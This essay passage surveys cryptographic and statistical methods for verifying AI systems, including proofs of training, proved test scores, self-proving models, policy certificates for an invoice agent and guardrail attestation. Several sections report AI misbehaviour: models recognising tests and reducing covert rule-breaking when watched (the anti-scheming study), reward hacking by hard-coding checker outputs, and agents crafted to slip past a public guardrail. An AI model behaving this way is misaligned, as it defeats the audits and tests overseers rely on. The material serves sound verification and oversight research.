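An auditor with access to the training data can check the training by repeating it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) do this by controlling the rounding differences between GPUs, and report about 6 seconds per step on the VGG-11 task. But the trainer has to trust the auditor with the data, and the auditor needs enough hardware to repeat the training.

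### A proposal for frontier models

None of the systems in Xia and colleagues' comparison proves *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to do this in June 2026. It relies on spot checks:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting weights and a description of the model and training procedure.
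2. During training, he publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. Meanwhile, a device belonging to the auditor fingerprints the traffic between his machines, which makes it hard to invent a training run that never took place.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries in its results. The trainer reruns the step and proves that those entries are correct.

The proof would follow the GPU's own floating-point rounding, so it would not need the slightly different integer model that FlashProve and Sable use. If the auditor checked 4,605 random entries, she would miss a change that affected at least 1% of all entries only once in 10²⁰ attempts. But if the change affected only one entry in a million, she would catch it less than 1% of the time.

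Nobody has built the whole system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose. They estimate that it would add 2% to 10% to training costs and that a working proof of concept would take about three years. Of the thirteen open problems they list, the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with a million parameters, which they say nobody has demonstrated. This seems to conflict with their own paper's descriptions of zkDL and zkLoRA. They may mean a proof that follows floating-point arithmetic, which neither provides.

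The plan doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. The second omission matters for alignment because developers shape much of a model's behavior through reinforcement learning.

The proposal's immediate purpose is to enforce agreements between states or companies. For example, each proof could include a running total of the computation used, so that a trainer could not exceed an agreed cap without detection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that somebody still has to work out whether such a technical rule addresses the danger that prompted it, so the specification gap also applies to treaties.

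### Why a correct run can produce a bad model

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn on a slide that the equation Train(data, randomness) = *h* does not necessarily imply that the model *h* is accurate, robust, aligned or fair. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues give some reasons in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). The data may be skewed, and a proof that the trainer used them correctly won't reveal that. Even with flawless data and execution, training can get stuck on a poor solution.

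A deeper problem is that many different models fit the same data. Suppose every fraudulent invoice in the agent's training data had both a changed account number and a spelling mistake, and no legitimate invoice had either. A model that flags changed account numbers would get every training example right, and so would a model that flags spelling mistakes. But only the first would catch a fraudulent invoice that had a changed account number and no spelling mistakes.

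Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen measured this effect in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times on the same dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. On ordinary test questions from the same source, the 100 models had nearly the same accuracy, between 83.6% and 84.8%.

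The researchers then tried sentences designed to catch models that rely on shared words. One group of questions swapped the subject and object, asking, for example, whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on these questions ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Some models had apparently learned something about grammar, while others had learned to say yes when the words matched.

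BERT is tiny by current standards, and today's models would handle these sentences easily. But the 100 models diverged because their training data left the question open, and larger datasets still leave some questions open. A proof of training would have been equally valid for every one of the models. It would have fixed each model's seed, but nobody knows how to use a seed to predict how a model will handle the sentences about doctors and lawyers without running it.

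The experiment also shows why a proof of training should include who chose the random seed. A trainer who picks the seed could train 100 models with different seeds, publish whichever one suits him, and truthfully prove that he followed the stated procedure. Someone else should therefore supply the seed after the trainer has committed to the data and code.

### PAC verification

An alternative is to ignore the training and prove something about the trained model. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model that is 80% accurate. The buyer can check that figure by testing the model on a modest number of examples. It's harder to tell whether 80% is good, because that depends on how accurate a model for this task could be.

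Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff proposed *PAC verification* for this purpose. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. Let *D* be the distribution that examples come from, and let *L*(*h*) be the probability that model *h* gives the wrong label on an example from *D*. Let *H* be the class of models under consideration, and let opt be the lowest error that any model in *H* can approach. A model is ε-good if *L*(*h*) ≤ opt + ε. The protocol must meet two conditions for every distribution *D*:

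- **Completeness:** with an honest prover, the verifier ends up with an ε-good model with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, and however much computing power he has, the verifier accepts a model that is not ε-good with probability at most δ.

Neither condition depends on how the prover found the model. The verifier should reject a poor model even if the prover followed an excellent procedure to find it.

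The verifier can estimate *L*(*h*) by trying the model on labelled examples. The prover mainly has to convince her that nothing else in *H* would do much better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues show how he can do this for a simple class, such as all rules of the form "hold any bill above this amount". Suppose the prover offers a rule that is wrong on 11% of bills. He points out that 10% of all bills are fraudulent and under $1,000, and another 10% are genuine and over $5,000. A cutoff of $1,000 or more lets all the small frauds through, and a lower cutoff holds up all the large genuine bills. Every cutoff is wrong at least 10% of the time, so his rule is within one percentage point of the best. The verifier only has to check the 11% and the two 10% figures against her own sample.

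The saving grows with the number of cutoffs, for example when each of *d* suppliers has its own. Learning good cutoffs takes a number of examples roughly proportional to *d*. Verifying them with the 2020 protocol takes only about √*d*, if the verifier will accept up to twice the best possible error plus ε. For 10,000 suppliers, √*d* is 100, though both numbers must be multiplied by a factor that depends on the accuracy she wants. Shafer reports a version without the factor of two, and a proof that verifying takes at least about √*d* examples for every class, where *d* now measures the complexity of the class. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct a class for which verifying takes nearly as many examples as learning.

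*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general protocol that saves the verifier computation instead of examples. The verifier sends the prover a set of labelled examples, and the prover returns a model with a GKR proof that it is nearly the best in the class on those examples. The verifier needs as many examples as a learner would, but doesn't have to search for the best model.

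These protocols come closer to a guarantee about behaviour than a proof of training does, because they limit how often the model is wrong. But the results cover classes of models far simpler than large language models. A model can also be close to the best in *H* and still be wrong often, if every model in *H* is. And the verifier needs correct labels, so if she wants to verify that an agent does what the company wants, someone must first label examples of it doing so.

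### Proving a test score

A developer can also prove a model's test score. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer commits to the model's weights, runs the model on a test set and attaches a proof to each answer. The developer can then bundle these proofs together, or keep the individual answers private by producing one further proof of the overall score. A customer who later receives an answer can demand a proof that it came from the same weights. South and colleagues demonstrated this on small models, including a small version of GPT-2.

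A proved test score can still be misleading. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system that is much more accurate on white and male faces than on others, a difference that can't be seen from its overall accuracy. A developer who knew the test questions in advance could also train the model on them.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with that second problem by having the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts. For much the same reason, the verifier in Freivalds' check kept *r* secret until the prover had committed to C. Once the texts are chosen, the trainer proves the model's score on them. The score could measure how well the model predicts the next token, or how likely it is to refuse when refusing is the right response.

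zkLLMPoT proves nothing about the training steps, even though "PoT" stands for "proof of training". Its proving time therefore doesn't depend on how long training took. For one 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. They timed the main operations separately on made-up data and added up the results, so a complete system may be slower.

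What a certificate shows depends on the choice of test. Liang and colleagues cite published experiments in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's prediction error on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. The same kind of training increased the error on the original mix of text from 1.19 to 1.63. A certificate for the biomedical score would be valid and would show an improvement. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety or fitness for use.

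### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the auditor tests the invoice agent on 3,000 invoices, chosen independently and at random from the kind it will handle, and it makes no serious mistakes. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 0.1%, the probability of making none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, if an agent makes no serious mistakes in *n* such tests, the 95% upper bound on its rate is roughly 3/*n*.

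For one company's invoices, that may be good enough. But if a provider uses the same model to handle 10 million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% allows 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure. If each test took 131 seconds to prove, as for Liang and colleagues' largest model, one GPU would need about four and a half days for 3,000 tests and 125 years for 30 million.

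The calculation also assumes that future invoices come from the same distribution as the test invoices. Suppose the agent always fails on an unusual kind of invoice that makes up 1 in 10,000 of those it receives. The auditor has a 74% chance of seeing none of them in 3,000 tests. If fraudsters discover the weakness and raise the share of such invoices to 1 in 20, the failure rate becomes 5%, fifty times the bound, even though the proof of the test score is still valid.

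A test score is an average over inputs that the auditor chose, and fraudsters have no reason to choose the same ones. Cryptographers avoid this problem by letting the adversary choose the inputs, as in the signature game.

### Models that recognise a test

The statistics can fail even when a bookkeeper would notice no difference between the test invoices and real ones, because the model may still detect some sign that it is in a test and behave differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

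Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, meaning that if it rated one random test transcript and one random real one, it would give the test transcript the higher probability of being a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for anyone testing agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now more than a year old, and newer models may well be better at this.

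There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Training meant to prevent such actions reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across the tests. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief made covert actions less common. They could not rule out that the rate fell partly because the models recognised tests more often.

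If the invoice agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, passing 3,000 tests puts a bound on its failure rate only in situations that look like tests to it. Committing to the weights before choosing the questions doesn't fix this, because a model can recognise a test without having seen the questions beforehand.

An auditor could instead grade real work. South and colleagues suggest that customers challenge a provider at random to prove which model gave an answer. The auditor could extend this idea by having the provider commit each day to a complete log of requests and answers. She would then pick 3,000 requests at random, demand proof of which model answered each one, and have people grade the answers. The model could not have singled those requests out, because nobody had chosen them when it answered. If all 3,000 answers were good, the 0.1% bound would hold for that day's traffic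 with 95% confidence. But the company would already have paid the bills, and the agent could still behave differently the next day.

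## Can an answer or action carry its own proof?

Auditing yesterday's payments shows the company only what the agent did yesterday. If the bank checked every payment order before sending any money, the agent's average record would matter much less. Its ability to recognise a test would also matter much less, because it would face the same check every time.

In 1997 George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier of a program also provides a proof that the program obeys the user's safety policy. The user checks the proof before running the program, and doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof.

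### Self-proving models

A model with a high average score can still get a particular answer wrong. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training the model to prove each answer to a verifier, which here is a short program that people write by hand and analyse mathematically. They call such a model *self-proving*.

Their main example is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both of two given numbers. For 212 and 159 it is 53. To prove this, the model supplies two more whole numbers, 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two checks:

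1. 53 divides both 212 and 159.
2. 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that the greatest common divisor is at least 53. The second shows that it is no larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples, including 53. A wrong answer always fails one of the checks. For example, 51 fails the first because it doesn't divide 212. The number 1 divides both, but it fails the second because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53.

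In general, the verifier may question the prover over several rounds before accepting or rejecting his answer to a question *x*. The verifier must be complete and sound for every *x*, with a stated limit *s* on the probability of accepting a wrong answer. In the greatest common divisor example, the verifier only reads the two multipliers, and *s* = 0.

Neither property depends on the trained model. The model's skill is measured separately by its *verifiability*, the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when *x* comes from a stated distribution. A model is β-self-proving if this probability is at least β. Such a model answers correctly with probability at least β − *s*, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*.

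The verifier's soundness follows from its own rules, so people can prove that it holds for every input before anyone has trained a model. It holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power that has read the verifier's code. An honest prover that always succeeds also exists, but the trained model only imitates it. Nobody knows how to prove that a large trained network will find a valid proof for every input, so researchers estimate how often it does on a sample. The user therefore gets a worst-case guarantee against accepting a wrong answer, but only an average-case estimate of how often she will get a usable answer.

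This helps when the inputs change, as they did when fraudsters sent the agent more of the invoices it always got wrong. After such a change, the verifier would reject more of a self-proving model's answers, but each wrong answer would still pass with probability at most *s*. A user whose answer is rejected can ask again, and the probability that a wrong answer passes in any of *k* attempts is at most *ks*, which is still tiny if *s* is one in a billion.

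### Training a model to prove its answers

Amit and colleagues describe two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model learns to imitate an honest prover, which can be an ordinary program when the task is computing greatest common divisors. Researchers record conversations in which the verifier accepted the prover's answer, and train the model to predict the prover's side token by token.

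When proofs are hard to find, researchers can sometimes start with the proof and construct the question from it. For example, they can multiply primes and ask the model to factor the product. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn patterns in how the researchers built the questions, and do worse on questions from other sources.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, transcript learning reaches an expected verifiability of at least 1 − ε after

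*N* = 4*C*²*B*₁²*B*₂²/ε²

transcripts. Here *C* is the most tokens the prover ever sends in one conversation, *B*₁ limits how sharply the model's outputs change with its weights, and *B*₂ limits the size of the weights. Halving the failure rate therefore takes four times as many transcripts, and so does doubling the length of the proofs. But the theorem assumes that the model's chance of matching an honest transcript is a concave function of its weights, roughly a single hill with no lesser peaks where training could get stuck. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true of neural networks in general.

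The other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, needs no honest transcripts. The model attempts an answer and a proof, and training raises the probability of attempts that the verifier accepts. Amit and colleagues show that, on average, each update moves the weights in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. Running a verifier is much cheaper than collecting the human ratings that many developers use to train chatbots, but it gives only a yes or a no at the end. A model that never succeeds would learn nothing, so Amit and colleagues start with transcript learning.

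They tested both methods on a small GPT-style model with 6.3 million parameters. They trained it on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, then tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

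After plain transcript learning, the model's answers were nearly always right, but it failed to prove about two in five of the correct ones. Training with verifier feedback helped, but that run took more than a month on one GPU.

Training was much quicker, at about 75 minutes per run, when the transcripts included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the two multipliers. The models proved more answers than they could have with only the number of steps shown in training, so they had learned more than how to copy those steps.

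An ordinary program can find a greatest common divisor and its proof almost instantly, so the experiment is valuable because it shows that a neural network can learn to prove its answers at all. Each task also needed its own model. In the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, Paradise (2026), one of the researchers, lists as an open problem whether one model could learn to prove its answers to many different verifiers.

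### When the checker is not sound

AI developers have adopted training on verifier feedback more readily than provable soundness. Paradise links this kind of training to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which Nathan Lambert and colleagues used to train the language model Tülu 3 in November 2024. Other researchers soon applied it to medical questions and robotics. But Paradise notes that "So far, Verifiers have rarely been provably sound". Suppose a checker tests a program on ten inputs and rewards the model if all ten outputs are right. The model could earn the reward by writing a program that only stores those ten outputs. A sound verifier would reject such a program, except with probability *s*.

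*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training with a stricter checker. The model submits a program with notes on why it is correct. A program verifier combines these with the specification to produce logical conditions, which an automatic solver tries to prove. The model may not change the specification, and a separate audit of the submission can overrule the verifier.

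The specification must be frozen because a model that could edit it could make almost any program pass. But a frozen specification can still be incomplete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

### Turning a payment policy into a polynomial

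The bank needs to know whether a payment order obeys the company's policy, however the agent arrived at it. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes that agents attach proofs of compliance to important actions, such as approving an invoice, and describes this as a cryptographic version of proof-carrying code. The proposal does not restrict how the agent works inside, so the bank could demand these proofs from an agent it knows nothing about.

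Gabbay's method turns each condition into an expression that equals zero when the condition holds and is positive when it doesn't:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)².
- "P and Q" becomes the expression for P plus the expression for Q.
- "P or Q" becomes the two expressions multiplied together.
- A limit on the size of a number becomes a *range check*, which is 0 if the number is within the limit and 1 if it isn't.
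- "Every row of this table meets condition P" becomes the sum of the expression for P over all the rows.

None of these expressions can be negative, so a sum is zero only if every part is zero, and a product is zero only if at least one factor is. The squares prevent errors from cancelling. Without them, "the payee is 7 and the amount is 400" would become (*r* − 7) + (*a* − 400), which is also zero for a payment of 399 to payee 8.

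Now take the policy "the payee is 7 or 9, and the amount is at most 500". If *r* is the payee's number and *a* is the amount in dollars, the policy becomes

(*r* − 7)²(*r* − 9)² + *c*(*a*),

where *c*(*a*) is the range check, equal to 0 if *a* is at most 500 and 1 otherwise. A payment of 400 to payee 9 gives 2² × 0² + 0 = 0, so it obeys the policy. A payment of 400 to payee 8 gives 1² × (−1)² + 0 = 1, so the bank rejects it. A payment of 600 to payee 9 also gives 1, this time because of the range check.

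The certificate identifies the policy, the action and the settings of the proof system. It also contains a proof that some private data *w* makes the policy's expression zero. When the policy covers many rows, this is a claim about a large sum, which the sum-check protocol can prove.

In this small example the bank can see *r* and *a* and work out the answer itself, so a certificate would add nothing. A certificate becomes useful when the policy depends on records the company wants to keep private, or on a calculation the bank doesn't want to repeat. The company could prove that the payee is on its supplier list and that the amount matches a purchase order, without showing the bank either document. But it would first have to commit to both documents, because the proof only shows that suitable data exist. An agent that was free to invent a purchase order could always produce a matching one.

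A policy can also require the agent to show how it reached a result. Gabbay illustrates this with powers of two. A table that certifies 2² = 4 must also contain 2¹ = 2 and 2⁰ = 1, and the entries for 2² and 2¹ must each point to the entry they build on. An entry for 2² = 4 fails on its own, even though it is true, because the steps behind it are missing. A company could use the same structure for payments, so that a payment passes only if it points to an approval that points to an order.

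This is still a proposal, and Gabbay gives no figures for how long a proof would take to produce. He is still translating the logic into a form that existing proof systems can handle efficiently. If the software that translates a policy into equations has a bug, a valid proof would certify the wrong condition.

### A hundred valid payments

Suppose a fraudster takes over payee 9's account and tricks the agent into paying it 400 dollars a hundred times. For each payment, the policy's expression is zero. A certificate for the whole batch would also be valid, because the sum of a hundred zeros is zero. The company has lost 40,000 dollars under a policy whose author presumably meant to make large losses impossible without someone noticing. (The policy also allows a payment of −400, since that is less than 500.)

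The company could add a daily limit of 1,000 dollars. To check a limit on a single payment, the bank needs to see only that payment, but to check a daily total it needs a complete list of the day's payments. If the agent supplies the list, it can leave payments out, so the bank should keep the list itself. Even then, the agent could pay the fraudster 1,000 dollars a day for forty days. A monthly limit would stop that sooner, but it might also block honest payments in a busy month.

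Gabbay writes that the specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone", and relies on human oversight and risk management to deal with it. He leaves open whether anyone could write down the full purpose of such a policy.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Companies also want to rule out things that are hard to express as equations, such as abusive replies. They often use a *guardrail*, a program that screens what an agent reads, writes or does and blocks anything it classifies as unacceptable. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others are themselves language models. Someone using a company's agent normally can't tell whether the guardrail the company advertises is running.

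Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, address this with attestation:

1. The developer puts the guardrail inside a public wrapper program, which handles everything that goes into or out of the agent.
2. He loads the wrapper into a protected area of a server, and the hardware records a fingerprint of it. Only then does he load his private agent.
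3. For each reply, the server's security hardware signs a document that contains the wrapper's fingerprint and a hash of the user's message and the reply.
4. The user works out the fingerprint from the published code and checks that it matches. She also checks the hash and the signature.

If everything matches, she knows that the reply came from an agent running behind the published guardrail. She doesn't learn the agent's private instructions.

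The team built this on Amazon's servers for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, and changed the signed document and the reply 100 times each. The user's check caught every change.

Running in the protected area made replies and guardrail checks 25% to 38% slower, with an average slowdown of 34% according to Jin and colleagues. Signing added about a tenth of a second, and the user's check took about 5 milliseconds. The server cost 19.2 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary server that could run the agent, which cost about 1 cent. That is still much less than the cost of proving a large model's whole computation, but the user has to trust Amazon's hardware and the software that controls it.

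She also has to trust the companies that run the models. In the experiments, the agent's model and the safety guardrail's model both ran on outside servers, which the wrapper contacted over the internet. The attestation covers the wrapper's code, so she knows that the wrapper requested a safety rating and acted on the result. It doesn't prove which model produced that rating.

Even a guardrail that runs correctly can make mistakes. In the team's tests, the guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of what it flagged as unsafe was harmless. The attestation would be equally valid for the 46% it missed.

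A dishonest developer could also deliberately search for misleading answers that get past the guardrail, because its code is public and he can test his agent against his own copy. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that gives false advice while presenting a valid proof. Cryptographic schemes are public too, but they have security proofs, and nobody has one for a guardrail like Llama Guard. For these reasons, Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety.

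The attestation's value therefore depends on the guardrail. If the guardrail is the payment rule above, proof that it ran and approved an order also shows that the order met the rule. If the guardrail is a language model trained to recognise dangerous replies, the proof shows only that the model let this reply through.

### Which tasks have a standard to check against?

A lack of proof systems is rarely the obstacle. Building on the sum-check protocol, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every yes-or-no question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with an efficient verifier. This includes many questions that nobody knows how to answer in a reasonable time, although for those the honest prover may need an impractical amount of computing power. But someone first has to state the question precisely, as with the colouring theorem.

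Many useful tasks meet that requirement. A program can check a formal mathematical proof or check a timetable for clashes. It can also check code against a specification, or a payment against a policy, as long as somebody has written the specification or policy.

Other questions have a definite answer that a program can't find from the data it receives. If the company asks whether the goods arrived, the answer depends on what is in the warehouse. A signed delivery note lets the bank check who vouched for the delivery. But that person may have signed without opening the boxes, and a certificate that relies on the note would still be valid.

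It is also easier to check what an agent does than what it fails to do. An agent that never pays anyone meets the policy about payees and amounts. The company could add a rule that the agent must pay every approved bill within 30 days, which a program can check once the deadline has passed. But the company also wants the agent to query bills that look odd, and no one has a complete definition of "odd" that a program could check against.

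Some tasks have no written standard. It takes judgement to decide whether a price is fair, a letter to a supplier is misleading or a piece of advice is good. Researchers have tried training a verifier for such cases instead of writing one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains two models together, a prover that tries to persuade and a verifier that decides whether to believe it. Researchers hope the pair will give more reliable answers than the verifier could alone, even if their way of arguing is not mathematically sound. But the prover could learn to exploit weaknesses in the verifier, and nobody has proved a limit on how often that would happen.

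The company could instead have a person check the agent's decisions. But *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. An accountant who has already read two hundred invoices that day may make mistakes.

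## Could alignment itself be written as a statement to be proved?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people could write down much more of what they want from AI systems than they have so far, and then refuse to run any system without a proof that it meets those requirements. They extend proof-carrying code from programs to whole systems, including hardware. Under their plan, a bank's payment server or a machine that makes DNA to order would accept a job only if it came with a proof that the job met the machine's written requirements.

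Whoever checks the proof doesn't need to trust its supplier, even if the supplier is an AI more intelligent than any person. Such an AI might persuade an auditor that a false statement is true, but it can't produce a valid proof of that statement.

Nobody knows how to prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore propose using AI tools to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program. People would then verify the program and run it in place of the network.

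### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Proofs about payments and DNA have to account for the world outside the computer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Tegmark, Omohundro, the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and others, describes how this could work. Their approach needs a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

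Suppose the company that uses the invoice agent worries that fraudsters will take over a supplier's bank account. According to its world model, the chance of a takeover on any day is at most 1 in 10,000, whatever happened on earlier days, and someone discovers every takeover within 20 days. The specification requires the chance of the company losing more than $20,000 this way in a year to be less than 1 in 1,000. The bank lets the agent pay this supplier at most $1,000 a day.

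One takeover costs at most 20 × $1,000 = $20,000, so the company can lose more than that only if at least two takeovers happen in the year. A year contains 66,430 pairs of days, and for any given pair, the chance of a takeover on both days is at most 1 in 100 million. The chance of two or more takeovers is therefore at most 66,430 in 100 million, or about 1 in 1,500, which proves that the specification is met.

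This proof holds however the agent reasons and whatever it is trying to do, because the bank enforces the daily cap. But it assumes a takeover rate of 1 in 10,000. If fraudsters get better and the true rate rises to 1 in 500, about one year in six will have two or more takeovers. The proof would still be valid, but its model would no longer describe the company's situation.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop this approach. Its central idea is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that helps experts build world models and proofs and lets another AI act only within limits they have verified.

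### How secrecy got its definition

The optimists can also point to the history of encryption. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* quotes Vaikuntanathan as saying the state of machine learning reminds him of cryptography in the 1950s and 1960s. Cryptographers then were building systems that worked, but they had no comprehensive theory of why.

Cryptographers did have one rigorous definition of security, *perfect secrecy*, which Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. It means that an encrypted message gives an eavesdropper no information about its contents, however much computing power she has. But perfect secrecy requires a secret key at least as long as the message, and it is impossible for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key. For practical schemes, people mostly asked whether an eavesdropper could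 recover the whole message.

A scheme for playing poker by telephone showed that that standard was too low. Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman proposed in 1979 that players encrypt each card by raising its number to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime. Richard Lipton found a way to cheat. If the prime is 11, the only nonzero remainders that square numbers leave are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and encryption never moves a card into or out of this group. With a secret power of 3, for example, card 3 becomes 5 and card 2 becomes 8, so an opponent who sees an 8 knows that the card isn't a 3. With a huge prime, the opponent couldn't recover the card but could still tell whether it was in the group, which is enough to gain an advantage at poker.

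In 1982 Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a definition, *semantic security*, that rules out every leak of this kind. It requires that seeing a message's encrypted form improves Eve's chance of efficiently working out anything about the message only negligibly. An equivalent definition uses a game. Eve chooses two messages of the same length, the challenger tosses a coin to decide which one to encrypt, and Eve guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient Eve can guess correctly with probability more than negligibly above 1/2.

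Any public-key scheme that always encrypts a given message the same way fails this test, because Eve can encrypt both messages herself and see which result matches. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random. In their scheme, the receiver publishes a number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and a suitable number *z* that is not a square modulo *n*. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number modulo *n*. To send a 1, he also multiplies that square by *z*. The receiver can tell squares from non-squares because she knows the primes, and the proof assumes that nobody else can do so efficiently.

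People used the word "secret" loosely for a long time before it was defined precisely, and the definition takes only a few lines. Somebody might write a similarly short and precise definition of "aligned".

### Security games for AI

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) attempt a first step toward such a statement in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They describe an AI system as a pair of procedures. LEARN turns data into a model, and INFER uses the model to turn a prompt and its context, such as stored instructions or retrieved emails, into a result. They express everything people want from the result as a *predicate*, φ, a condition that is either true or false for each combination of prompt, context and result.

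In the completeness game, which has no attacker, the challenger trains the system, an efficient algorithm picks a prompt and context without access to the model, and INFER produces a result. The system is *p*-complete if, for every such algorithm, the result satisfies φ with probability at least *p*.

In the security game, an adversary picks the prompt. Depending on the version, she may also choose the context, inspect the model, query it or tamper with its training data. She wins if the result fails φ. Her *advantage* is how much her chance of winning exceeds 1 − *p*. If a system is 99% complete and she can make it fail 5% of the time, her advantage is four percentage points. A second predicate, ψ, excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to claim that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

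Villa and colleagues then break φ into separate criteria. The first is helpfulness, which requires a result to be both correct and useful. If a user asks when her next meeting is and the system replies that it is the one after her current meeting, the answer is correct but useless. The second is harmlessness, and a third can be keeping private data out of the result.

One system can try to meet some of these criteria while another checks the rest. Villa and colleagues call the first the "creative" oracle, which proposes a result, and the second the "boring" oracle, which accepts it or replaces it with an empty result. They prove that if each system is complete and secure for its own criteria, the combination is complete and secure for all of them. For example, the invoice agent could propose payments while another model checked them for signs of fraud.

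This kind of precision can expose conflicts between goals. A strict definition of privacy requires that an adversary who knows all but one of the training examples, and sees the finished model, can't tell which of two candidates was the remaining example. Villa and colleagues show that no useful model can meet this definition. Suppose someone reverses the labels on a set of cat and dog pictures one at a time. If no single change has a noticeable effect on the model, even thousands of changes together have almost none. A model trained on the correct labels would then be practically the same as one trained on the reversed labels, so it couldn't have learned to tell cats from dogs. Engineers use weaker definitions that let each example have a small but noticeable effect.

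But the games don't include a way to decide whether a result is good. Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", meaning that no program can compute it, and they let whoever sets the system's objectives decide what φ requires. If a developer wants a model to output the claim that elephants can fly, a model that does so satisfies φ.

The signature game avoids this difficulty because the challenger can check the signature and the list of messages that Eve asked him to sign. In the security game for AI, a person or another model has to decide whether the adversary has won, which affects what a proof could mean. Cryptographers prefer *falsifiable* assumptions, a notion from Moni Naor's 2003 work. If somebody breaks a falsifiable assumption, an efficient test can confirm it. If two accountants disagree about whether a payment was harmful, no such test can settle whether the system's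 security has failed.

Even deciding when φ should accept the empty result requires judgement. If φ accepted it for every bill, a system that never paid anyone would be perfectly complete, so somebody has to define which bills look odd enough to hold back.

### A moving target

Goldwasser, who helped define secrecy, doubts that alignment has a comparable definition. She was initially interested in applying cryptographic tools to alignment, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). But she told the magazine she didn't know what "aligning with human values" meant, because those values seem to be "a moving target".

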